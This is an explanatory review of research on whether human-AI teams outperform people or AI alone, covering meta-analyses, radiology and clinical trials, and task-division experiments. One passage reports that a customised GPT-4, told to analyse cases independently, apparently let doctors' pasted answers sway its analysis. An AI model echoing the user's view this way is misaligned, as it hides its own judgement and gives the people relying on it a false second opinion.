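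These moderators overlap with whether the person or the AI was stronger. The next table includes the team's results against each member, which give a rough idea of their relative strength. When a team beat the AI by more than it beat the person, the AI was probably weaker.

| Group | Results | Team vs better member | Team vs person | Team vs AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
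| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |
| Numerical data | 24 | −1.08 | 0.84 | −1.05 |
| Images | 164 | 0.07 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Text | 96 | −0.17 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Published 2020 | 68 | −0.56 | 0.64 | −0.21 |
| Published 2021 | 107 | −0.47 | 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Published 2022 | 130 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Published 2023 | 65 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.67 |

On creation tasks, teams outperformed the AI by much more than they outperformed the person, so the AI seems usually to have been weaker than the person. On decision tasks, the AI seems usually to have been stronger. The advantage of creation tasks and the advantage of having a stronger person might therefore each partly explain the other. But only 34 results came from creation tasks, so they can't account for most of the 121 results in which the person was stronger.

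The improvement over the years is similarly ambiguous. Vaccaro and colleagues see "potential signs of progress", perhaps because researchers had begun designing experiments to produce complementarity. But teams' lead over the person alone hardly changed between 2020 and 2022, while their result against the AI alone rose from −0.21 to 0.82. One would expect this pattern if later experiments used AI systems that were weaker relative to the participants, even if no one had become better at using advice. Deliberately matching human and AI accuracy could have contributed.

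The text results don't fit the pattern as well. In those studies, the AI seems to have been slightly weaker than the person on average, yet teams still scored a little below their better member. The uncertainty is wide enough that this may be due to chance.

Vaccaro and colleagues tested each moderator separately and say they had too few studies to examine how moderators interact. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) tentatively linked feedback on whether answers were right to better team results in the same 74 studies.

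### The size of the gap

The meta-analysis records whether the human or the AI was stronger, but not by how much. It groups an AI that leads by 1 point with one that leads by 30, and has no separate group for pairs that were nearly equal.

The dataset includes Bansal and colleagues' matched experiment. Going by the main study's scores, the beer reviews would count as a case where the AI was stronger and the book reviews as one where the person was stronger, although both gaps were narrow.

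Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate their main result with two tasks from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. Both tasks used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate. On hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than the AI alone. On bird photographs, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was more than either alone. People were more accurate than the AI only on the bird photographs, but the gap between them was also narrower there, at 8 points compared with 18, so the example can't show whether the results differed because of who was more accurate or because of the size of the gap.

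Vaccaro and colleagues describe their plot of the 315 accuracy results as showing mostly losses where the AI was stronger and mostly gains where the person was. If teams gained most at equal accuracy and did worse as the gap widened in either direction, there would be losses on both sides, wherever one member was far ahead. A peak near equality is still possible, because the plot's colours show only whether a team gained or lost, not by how much.

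The averages give no sign that the gap between the person and the AI was narrower when the person was stronger, though it may have been. When the AI was stronger, teams scored 0.74 above the person and 0.53 below the AI, so the AI led by roughly 1.3 standard deviations. When the person was stronger, teams scored 2.20 above the AI and 0.40 above the person, so the person led by roughly 1.8. These sums are crude, because each g has its own standard deviation and a few extreme results could have raised the 2.20. Even so, if only the size of the gap mattered, there would be little reason to expect teams with a stronger person to do so much better.

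A reanalysis could settle much of this by using the difference between the person's score and the AI's instead of the two groups. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues have made their data public, but nobody appears to have published such an analysis. Vaccaro, the lead researcher, told MIT Sloan that effectiveness depended on how the person and the AI worked together, and not necessarily on how well either performed alone.

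### Using the same scores twice

The standalone scores determine both which group a result falls into and which member the team has to beat. This alone can produce much of the split. Suppose an AI's advice always raised people's scores by half a standard deviation, however good the AI was. Teams would beat their better member by 0.5 standard deviations whenever the person was stronger than the AI. If the AI led by 1.3 standard deviations on average in the other group, those teams would fall 0.8 short of it on average. People would benefit equally in both groups, but only the teams with a stronger person would achieve complementarity.

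In the real data, people benefited more from a stronger AI (0.74) than from a weaker one (0.40), but the extra benefit was much smaller than the AI's lead. The result still helps anyone deciding whether to use the AI alone, but it isn't direct evidence that people make better choices when they are the stronger member of the team.

Chance inflates the higher score, which makes teams look slightly worse in both groups. It therefore can't explain the gain when the person is stronger.

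### Preregistration and peer review

Researchers often preregister a study, publicly committing to certain analyses in advance so that they can't pick the most striking ones afterwards. Vaccaro and colleagues' supplement shows that they preregistered moderators including task type, data type and publication year, but not whether the human or the AI performed better alone. They could hardly have found such a strong difference there by trying a dozen moderators and reporting the best. Preregistering it would, however, have fixed how they defined the comparison, including whether to use the size of the gap between human and AI performance.

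Nature Human Behaviour published the reviewers' comments in its *Peer Review Information*. The version they first saw, in 2023, covered only 25 papers and also reported experiments on writing code with GPT-3. One reviewer asked for an analysis of which study features were associated with complementarity, and the researchers added the moderators in response.

Another reviewer argued that either the human or the AI often dominates a task, so working together is unlikely to improve average performance. The reviewer thought people stay involved in high-stakes work because of concern about rare errors. The researchers replied with a list of experiments, including the one by Bansal and colleagues, in which teams had outperformed both the human and the AI working alone. They did not analyse whether the gaps between human and AI accuracy were smaller in those experiments.

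A reviewer who joined for the second round asked the researchers to report complementarity and augmentation separately for cases where the AI was stronger and cases where the person was stronger. The researchers then added the separate models that gave −0.53 and 0.39. No reviewer asked how the results changed with the size of the gap between the person and the AI.

### The October 2026 update

The same three researchers released a much larger meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), in October 2026. AI agents find the papers, decide which ones qualify, extract the numbers and repeat the process on a schedule as new studies appear. *AutoAnalysis* covers only generative AI, such as language models and image generators. The earlier meta-analysis covered mostly older kinds of AI, and the two have almost no studies in common.

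The agents screened 15,495 records and included 420 papers, which gave 1,955 results. Teams outperformed the person alone on average (g = 0.53, confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, teams did worse on average than the better member alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

The average team again did better than the person alone but worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The loss looks somewhat larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to −0.20. The 171 results also come from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that researchers who test the AI alone may study different kinds of task from those who don't.

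The strongest predictor of augmentation was relative performance. Teams beat the person alone by a wide margin when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was stronger, a significant difference (p = 0.007). When the person is stronger, a team that beats the person also achieves complementarity, so the newer studies seem to offer less support than the older ones for a sizeable gain in such teams. A modest gain would still fit what the researchers report. In the text, they give no effect size for either group and don't list relative performance among the features associated with complementarity.

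AI systems again outperformed people mainly on decision tasks, while the two performed about equally on creation tasks. The effects of task type and relative performance are therefore as hard to separate as in the earlier dataset. The researchers also again group results by whether the human or the AI was stronger, rather than by the size of the gap.

Teams did better relative to their better member when the person and the AI divided the work (p = 0.031), which is consistent with the two successful examples from the earlier meta-analysis. Explanations were associated with greater augmentation, although they had made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not adjust for the number of moderators they tested. If researchers test ten features that make no real difference, at least one will reach a p-value of 0.031 or lower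 about a quarter of the time.

The agents may also make mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check random samples. That model agreed with 90% of the decisions made from titles and abstracts and 83% of those made from full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. The researchers treat these as sanity checks and want larger, independent ones.

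### Evidence from health care

In 2025, Liu, Zhang and colleagues published a separate meta-analysis of 52 studies of human-AI teams in health care. According to Qian (2026), in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, they found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. They also found that clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with the AI, with one handing the case to the other. Qian gives no effect sizes and does not say whether the results depended on whether the clinician or the AI performed better alone.

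The clinical comparisons from Campagner and colleagues show the same overall pattern as the broader meta-analyses. The AI was stronger in all four cases without complementarity. These seven comparisons are too few to establish a rule, but they come from experts making medical judgements, whereas many participants in the 2024 meta-analysis were online workers.

*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models. In studies that compared clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two together, the combination did not always beat the AI alone. The researchers describe the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain. Only three studies measured time, and on average they found almost no difference. Clinicians wrote better clinical documents with a model's help, but roughly 26% to 36% of the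 documents still contained factual errors or had comparable error rates, depending on the study.

Reviews that count favourable studies can give a more optimistic impression. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most of them reported benefits for human-AI teams, particularly in diagnosis. But the studies defined effectiveness inconsistently, and a reported benefit may be only augmentation, where the team outperforms the human alone but not the AI alone.

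## Why teams tend to lose when the AI is stronger and gain when the person is

The 2024 meta-analysis shows that teams usually did worse than a stronger AI and better than a stronger person, but it does not establish why. The experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as their illustration, from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, may help explain this. Besides the hotel reviews and bird photographs, it had a third task, labelling satellite images, with an AI of the same accuracy.

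| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Room for gain if errors are independent | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 15 points | 69% |
| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 14 points | 90% |
| Satellite images | about 90% | 73% | 7 points | No significant change |

If errors were independent, the review and bird tasks had about the same room for gain. A shortage of cases that only one member got right therefore probably doesn't explain why only the bird team achieved complementarity. The satellite task fits the general pattern less well, because the AI's advice made no significant difference there even though people had their largest lead over the AI.

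The 69% and 90% figures match the scores of participants who also saw descriptions of the AI's weak spots. Participants who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better overall than unaided people on any of the three tasks. Each group had only about 25 people, and even with the descriptions, the gain on the bird task was barely significant (p = 0.048).

### Knowing when to trust the AI

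Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than an AI are also better at deciding when to trust it. Someone who knows birds can recognise when the AI misidentifies one, whereas someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little knowledge to check the AI's answer against. Let p be the chance that people keep their answer when only they are right, and q the chance that they take the AI's answer when only it is right. If the suggestion is correct, p + q should be higher when the person is stronger.

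The bird results support this less than they seem to. The AI usually confused two species of woodpecker. People could tell these birds apart unaided, but those who saw only the AI's answer often followed it and did worse on those photographs than people working alone. Those who also saw a description of the AI's confusion did not have this difficulty. On satellite images, where people were even more accurate, they corrected many of the AI's errors without any warning.

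The people judging reviews were also warned, in the descriptions, that the AI was right on only 40% of very short reviews and 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, but they made little use of this. When there are only two possible answers, people can still use an AI that is usually wrong by choosing the opposite. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on these two kinds of review and copied it on the rest would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%, without reading any of them. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

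People's accuracy is also different from their knowledge of how accurate they are. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, separated the two using data from 227 radiologists who assessed chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. He called radiologists well calibrated if their average confidence was close to their actual accuracy. Overall, the AI raised accuracy only from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists one standard deviation better calibrated gained about 0.5 percentage points more than equally accurate colleagues, while those one standard deviation more accurate gained about 0.7 points less than equally calibrated colleagues.

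Leaving out calibration lowers the second figure to about 0.3 points. This change implies that a radiologist one standard deviation above average in accuracy was typically about 0.7 standard deviations above average in calibration. Stronger radiologists therefore tended to know their own accuracy better, as the hypothesis suggests. However, this is partly because of how Martin measured calibration, since an overconfident radiologist who gets more cases right automatically has a smaller gap between confidence and accuracy. Some of his alternative measures of calibration were not significantly linked to how much radiologists gained.

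A radiologist can also be well calibrated on average without knowing which X-rays they have misread. *Who Should I Trust* cites earlier research showing that people's confidence is often a poor guide to whether they are right. The hypothesis about stronger people is plausible, but these studies don't test it directly, because they don't compare p and q between people who are stronger than their AI and people who are weaker.

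### A preference for one's own answer

The same split could occur if people favour their own answers but choose equally well in both cases. In more than 95% of the systems in the meta-analysis, the person made the final decision. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.4 whoever is stronger, and errors are independent. The last column of the table shows the results if people chose just as well but favoured neither side, with p and q both at 0.65.

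| Person alone | AI alone | Team that favours the person's answers | Team that favours neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 60% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| 80% | 80% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| 60% | 80% | 71.6% | 76.6% |

A team that favours the person's answers gains 1.6 points when the person is 20 points ahead and loses 8.4 points when the AI is 20 points ahead. A team that favours neither loses 3.4 points in both cases. Favouring the person's answers has such different effects because people are usually right to keep their own answer when they are stronger than the AI and usually wrong to keep it when they are weaker.

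The gain is still largest when the two are equally accurate. If the person's accuracy stays at 80%, the gain shrinks by about 0.16 points for every point the AI falls below them, but by 0.84 points for every point it rises above them. The team beats both members if the AI's accuracy is between 50% and about 86%. Studies could therefore show gains across a wide range of accuracy gaps when the person is stronger, but only across a narrow range when the AI is stronger.

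With the same p and q, the expected team scores on the three tasks above would be 67% for reviews, 84% for birds and 91% for satellite images. As in the experiment, this is a clear loss for reviews, a clear gain for birds and almost no change for satellite images. The bird team actually scored 90%, perhaps because the descriptions helped. The values of p and q are assumed, not estimated from the experiment, so the match shows only that the pattern can be explained without a difference in skill.

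The assumed values are realistic for some professionals. In Campagner and colleagues' four clinical comparisons where the AI was stronger, p was between 0.85 and 0.91 and q was between 0.16 and 0.41.

However, people's preference for their own answers can weaken with experience. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists after their hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. These figures measure agreement, so they don't show whether the radiologists learned to recognise the AI's mistakes or just became more willing to accept its findings.

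Some teams also do well with a stronger AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, but people who had its help generally did better than either the AI or unaided people. They caught most of the AI's mistakes and followed many of its correct recommendations where unaided people went wrong.

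### Counting the same evidence twice

A third possibility is that people treat the AI's advice as more independent of their own knowledge than it is, an error called correlation neglect. If a doctor's judgment and an AI's output both point to pneumonia because of the same shadow on an X-ray, their agreement adds little. A doctor who counts it as separate evidence becomes too confident.

Amin and colleagues model a person and an AI who each estimate an unknown quantity. Each has some clues from a large pool of equally informative ones and reports their average. Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. It measures shared information, which is related to error overlap but not the same.

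The person combines their own estimate, the AI's estimate and what they knew at the outset. They give each the weight that it would deserve if all three were independent. With τ for precision, meaning one divided by the average squared error, the team's average squared error is:

team error = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_0 is the precision of the person's starting knowledge, τ_H that of the person's clues, and τ_A that of the AI's clues. The first term is the error the team would have if the clues were separate, and the second is the penalty for overlap. In this model, the team would always beat both members if people allowed for the overlap correctly. When they don't, the outcome depends on how strong the AI is.

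The table assumes that the person's clues are as precise as their starting knowledge.

| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI precision at which the team beats both members, compared with the person's |
| --- | --- |
| 45% | Anything up to 155% |
| 67% | 68% to 110% |
| 85% | None |

With 67% overlap, the model predicts that a team can gain if the AI is up to 32% less precise than the person, but only up to 10% more precise. The range is wider on the side where the person is stronger, even though people in this model don't favour a source because it is their own. But a much weaker AI makes the person's estimates worse, so the model predicts gains for teams with a stronger person only if the overlap is low or the AI isn't too weak.

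*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) applies correlation neglect to choices between categories and varies how much people trust the AI. When people trust the AI less, its advice harms them in fewer situations, but using the AI alone becomes the better option at a lower level of AI ability. In a simulation, adjusting trust to the situation recovered about 2.6 points of accuracy with a strong AI and almost nothing with a weak one.

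### The radiology experiment

Martin used data from an experiment that Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) describe in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. The radiologists estimated how likely each condition was. The researchers compared these estimates with the combined judgement of five chest specialists, because many of the conditions have no definitive test.

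The AI agreed with the specialists more closely than 78% of the radiologists did. A statistical combination of the AI's predictions and the radiologists' unaided reports did better still, so each had useful information the other lacked. When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, they moved their own assessments about 18% closer to the AI's. Yet their assessments did not improve on average, because they got better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent but worse when it was unsure.

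To find out why, the researchers compared reports by the same radiologist on the same patient with and without the AI. In one design, the radiologists waited at least two weeks between readings so that they would be less likely to remember the first. The model that best fitted their behaviour was:

log-odds with the AI = 0.26 × the AI's evidence + 0.88 × the radiologist's own log-odds

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. An ideal reader would give a weight of 1 to both their own reading and the AI's prediction, counting only what the prediction adds to that reading. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same image.

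Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist and the AI each detect a faint shadow and estimate the chance of the condition at 30%. If their evidence were independent, the combined chance would be 62%. If both estimates are based on the same shadow, it should stay near 30%. A radiologist who used the weights in the formula would report about 40%. The real radiologists made a similar mistake. When the AI estimated the chance of a condition at 20% to 60%, they raised their own estimates on average, whereas an ideal reader would have lowered them.

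Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting the AI can't by itself make anyone's decisions worse. People who only underweight the AI move in the right direction but not far enough, so if they change a decision, they change it to the one an ideal reader would make. Automation neglect can therefore explain why people fall short of a stronger AI, but not why advice sometimes makes their decisions worse. The researchers explain that with the second mistake, treating the evidence as independent. Radiologists' assessments did become less accurate with the AI in the cases where this mistake would move them the wrong way.

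This is good evidence that preference for one's own answer and double counting can both affect the same people. It is weaker evidence about the split in the meta-analyses, because the experiment had only one AI, which was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The researchers also cite a separate analysis of their data in which a radiologist's unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict how much they gained from the AI. They conclude that, unless people can learn to combine the evidence better, it would usually be best to give each case either to the AI or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

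### When the AI's confidence is a good guide

How well people choose also depends on what the AI tells them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) asked 110 people to watch three-second animations of coloured dots and say which of four colours was most common. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer. They learned the correct answer after each of 100 animations.

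Each participant worked with one of five simulated AI systems. Four were 66% accurate but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

| AI alone | How well confidence separated right from wrong | Person before advice | Person after advice | Gain over the better member |
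| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 1 point |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 3 points |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 7 points |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 12 points |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 21 points |

In the first four rows, the teams did at least as well as the AI, and much better when its confidence was a good guide to whether it was right. We would expect losses from the meta-analysis, because the AI was 9 to 13 points more accurate than the people. Evidently, people who are less accurate than an AI can choose well if they can see when it is likely to be wrong. The accuracy gap was nearly the same in all four groups, so it can't explain why the teams' gain grew.

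In the last row, the person and the AI were close to equally accurate. The AI was 11 points less accurate than the one in the row above, but both teams scored 78%. The matched team's gain over its better member, which is the usual measure of complementarity, was 21 points instead of 12, almost entirely because that member scored 57% instead of 66%.

Each group had only 21 to 23 people, so the 1-point gain in the first row could easily be chance. At the highest setting, the AI is almost always more confident when right than when wrong, so people have a fairly easy decision, especially when they get feedback on every answer. Real systems may help much less.

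### How to tell the explanations apart

A direct test would have the same people work with several AI systems, some weaker and some stronger than they are, and answer each case before and after seeing the AI's advice. If stronger people are better at judging the AI's advice, p + q should rise as a person's lead over the AI grows. If people just favour their own answers, p should exceed q whether the person or the AI is stronger, and p + q should stay about the same.

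The researchers would have to account for how hard the cases are. Suppose they weaken an AI by adding errors on cases that people find easy. People will probably keep more of their own right answers on those cases, so p will rise even though their judgement hasn't improved. Comparing cases on which people were equally confident before seeing the advice would reduce this problem.

Changing who has the final say would also help separate the explanations. The AI's answer could stand unless the person overrides it, and people might then keep fewer of their own answers. If p fell to 0.4 and q rose to 0.9, the earlier example would reverse, and the team would lose when the person was stronger and gain when the AI was. If the original pattern persisted even when people favoured the AI's answers, that would count against the second explanation.

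To test for double counting, researchers need people to give probabilities, because a person can become too confident without changing their answer. They would also need to vary how much of the AI's information the person already has, which they could do by hiding some of it from the person. In the model of Amin and colleagues, giving the person facts that the AI lacks, such as a clinical history, doesn't change how much of the AI's information they share. If double counting is to blame, advice from a weak AI should do the most harm when the person has all the information the AI uses.

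## What a result at matched accuracy says about real use

A hospital that adopts an AI usually has to accept any accuracy gap between the AI and the hospital's doctors. An experiment that removes this gap may test a situation the hospital will never be in, but researchers still have good reasons to run one.

### The case for matching

When people and an AI are equally accurate, following the AI more often doesn't raise the team's score. In the earlier example, the AI is 80% accurate, and the person keeps 70% of the right answers that only they have (p = 0.7) and accepts 60% of those that only the AI has (q = 0.6). Suppose a new interface just makes people more compliant, so that p falls to 0.6 and q rises to 0.7. The team gains 2 points if the person is 60% accurate alone, which makes the interface look useful, but it gains nothing if the person is 80% accurate alone.

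A good interface is also more likely to produce complementarity when the person and the AI are equally accurate. Suppose another interface raises both p and q by 0.05. The matched team improves from 84.8% to 86.4%, further above both members. The team with the 60% accurate person improves from 75.6% to 77.8%, which is still below the AI's 80%. A researcher who looked only at whether the team beat both members would call the interface a failure for the second team, although it helped people in both teams choose better.

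Finally, people and AI are about equally accurate on some real tasks. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the AI and panels of people were only about 3 points apart. Organisations most need evidence about teams for tasks like these, because the best choice may depend on how well the people and the AI work together. If the AI were 30 points ahead, there would be little doubt about which to rely on.

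The second argument is weaker than it looks. In the example, the interface raised the unequal team's score by 2.2 points and the matched team's by only 1.6. A researcher could detect that improvement at any accuracy gap by comparing two interfaces with the same AI, and could report p and q to show whether it came from better choices or from compliance. Matching is most useful when a study reports only one overall score for each team.

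### From a possible gain to a likely one

A single team that beats both its members proves that complementarity is possible. How common it is in practice depends partly on how often real people and real AI systems are close in accuracy, and there is little evidence on this. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of a possible "research topic selection bias", in which the tasks and arrangements researchers choose to study may not represent practical uses of AI. Publishing every experiment would not remove this bias, because it comes from which experiments researchers decide to run.

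Studies closer to practice often leave out the numbers needed to fill this gap. In the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, 67 of the diagnostic studies compared clinicians with and without AI, but only 36 reported how the AI did alone. In the other 31, readers can't tell whether the AI was better or worse than the clinicians. Most studies in the review measured short-term task performance. Of 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment, four measured what happened to patients.

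A matched experiment may also contain a larger share of AI errors than ordinary work does, for example when researchers add cases the AI got wrong to lower its score. A hospital could partly correct for this by having its doctors and the AI work separately on a few hundred recent cases. It could calculate the room for gain and the skill bar from the number of cases only the doctors got right and the number only the AI got right, then check whether the experiment's p and q would clear that bar. This assumes that the doctors would respond to the new AI as the participants responded to theirs, so the hospital would still need to test its doctors working with the AI.

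### How long a match lasts

In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the AI got 65% of the law-school questions right and people in the pilot got 67%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight newer models on the same kind of exam. The table shows how six of them did on logical reasoning questions, the type used in the earlier experiment.

| Model | April 2025 exam (50 questions) | Ten earlier exams (633 questions) |
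| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 99.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.0% | 99.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 46.0% | 57.0% |

Kimi K2 Thinking also answered all 27 reading questions on the April 2025 exam correctly. That exam took place after the developers had finished collecting the models' training data, so the models can't have memorised it. The comparison with 65% is not exact, because Ku's questions have five options and the earlier experiment's had four. But the extra option makes guessing harder, so it can't explain the improvement.

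With a 99% accurate AI, a person choosing between answers can add at most 1 point. If the person is 67% accurate and the errors are independent, only the person is right in about 0.7 cases in 100, and only the AI is right in about 33. The skill bar is therefore about 49, compared with about 1.1 for the original pair. If the person never gave up a right answer and took the AI's right answer 95% of the time, the team would score about 1 point lower than the AI alone.

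Researchers could still match human and AI accuracy on this task by using one of the two small models at the bottom of the table. They might learn something about how people use advice, but few people with access to a 99% accurate model would choose one that gets barely half the questions right.

AI seems to have been close to an ordinary test-taker for only a short time. Ku notes that GPT-3.5 scored at the 40th percentile of people taking the exam, and its successor GPT-4 scored at the 88th.

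The gap can also depend heavily on which current model an organisation picks. In *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave 160 questions from a practitioners' licensing exam to five language models, all released in January or February 2025. DeepSeek-R1 got 96.7% right, while the other four scored between 50.6% and 66.3%. A practitioner who scored 65% would have closely matched two of these models but scored more than 30 points below DeepSeek-R1.

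### Clinicians working with a strong AI

Liu and colleagues then tested DeepSeek-R1, the best of the five, with ten practitioners on five real cases. The model wrote a diagnosis and treatment plan, which the practitioner reviewed and could change. Quality scores averaged 28.97 for practitioners alone and 33.62 for practitioners with the AI, which is clear augmentation. Liu and colleagues write that the teams also outperformed the AI alone, which would be complementarity, but their abstract gives figures only for the comparison with practitioners alone. The practitioners accepted about 74% of the AI's proposals unchanged and rejected fewer than 2%, so any lead over the AI had to come mostly from the 24% they modified.

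Five cases are too few to show how such a team would do on other patients. But practitioners averaged 163 seconds per case with the AI, compared with 479 seconds without it. A clinic that must have a practitioner approve every plan could get better plans in less time, whether or not the team outperforms the AI alone.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a larger randomised trial with 70 US doctors. Each worked through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders scored the answers on a 19-point scale covering the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps. An earlier study had found that doctors using a language model did worse than the model alone, so the researchers customised a version of GPT-4 to compare its assessment with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed, and comment on both.

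| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then consulted the AI | 82% |
| Doctors who used the AI from the start | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% or 90% |

The paper gives the AI's score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. On either figure, both groups of doctors showed augmentation and neither scored above the AI. Their shortfall was not statistically significant, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so this doesn't show that the teams were as good as the AI. If 87% is right, using the AI from the start closed 10 of the 12 percentage points between unaided doctors and the AI. That is a substantial success for the design, and testing only for complementarity would have missed it.

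The trial also showed that an AI's standalone accuracy can be hard to measure. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that the answers influenced its analysis. An AI that tends to agree with the doctor will share more of the doctor's errors in the team than it does when tested alone. Tests done beforehand may therefore underestimate the error overlap and overstate how much the team can gain.

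### Dividing the work across a gap

In both clinical studies, the doctor could revise every answer. Another approach is to give each case, or each part of the work, to the team member better suited to it. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Human-AI Collaboration* with 196 people and the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study. They trained one model to classify the images and another to predict, from earlier participants' answers, whether a person would classify an image correctly. The system compared the two models' outputs to decide which images to pass to a person.

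People working alone on a random selection of images were 67% accurate, and the AI was 76% accurate. On the images the AI passed to people, they scored 84.5% and the AI would have scored 60%. The whole team scored 80%, significantly better than people or the AI alone. The 84% listed for this team in the 2024 meta-analysis appears to be people's accuracy on the images they received, so the team's gain over the AI was about 4 points instead of 9.

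This is good evidence that a team can achieve complementarity despite a clear gap in accuracy between people and AI. The researchers chose the task partly because people and modern AI models perform about equally well on it, but the gap was 9 points. The method still worked because people didn't have to judge the AI's advice. They never saw its answers to the images it passed on, and they did about as well when they didn't know that an AI had chosen the images.

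A team's performance seems to depend on who assigns the cases. Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) report experiments in which either the AI passed cases to people or people passed them to the AI. The AI was the stronger member, and the team outperformed it only when the AI delegated. People tried to follow the strategy they had been given, but they were poor at judging their own ability. To delegate well, an AI also needs a good estimate of when people will be right. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, that estimate came from people's answers to similar images. A hospital would have to collect such data from its own doctors and update it as the doctors or the AI changed.

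*A Human-AI Collaborative Approach for Clinical Decision Making on Rehabilitation Assessment* (Lee, Siewiorek and colleagues, 2021) is harder to interpret. It tested a system that assessed stroke patients' arm movements. Therapists gave the system feedback on which measurements mattered for a particular patient, such as how far the elbow bent. In the meta-analysis, the AI was 12 percentage points more accurate than therapists working alone, but the paper's main results are F1-scores, which combine the share of the system's positive judgements that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Feedback raised the system's average F1-score from 0.84 to 0.91.

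These scores measure agreement with one therapist, whose judgements the researchers used both to train the AI and to mark its answers. Another therapist who disagreed would lose marks even for a reasonable judgement, so the AI may seem further ahead of therapists than it is. The improvement from feedback is more convincing, because it was measured on the same system before and after therapists contributed what they knew about the patient.

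Dividing the work did not improve on people working alone in *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (Lai, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2022), where people with writing experience edited an AI's summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Editing improved the drafts, but the edited summaries of Reddit posts were significantly worse than summaries people wrote from scratch, and there was no significant difference for news. People were better than the AI at this task, so the pattern in the meta-analyses would have suggested a gain from combining them.

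Another group edited drafts written by people, without knowing who had written them. Their Reddit summaries were also worse than those written from scratch, so the AI was not the only cause. Starting from a weak draft may have limited the editors. In Hemmer and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people gave their own answers for images that suited them.

The best division of work may also depend on which errors are easy for people to correct. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task*, Xu, Lien and Höllerer (2023) studied 78 professional annotators who drew boxes around faces in videos so that software could blur them. Removing a wrong box took two clicks, whereas adding a missing one could mean adjusting it across many frames. The study compared two versions of an AI with similar overall scores. One proposed many boxes, including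 doubtful ones, and the other proposed only high-confidence ones. Annotators who worked with the first version finished sooner and missed fewer faces.

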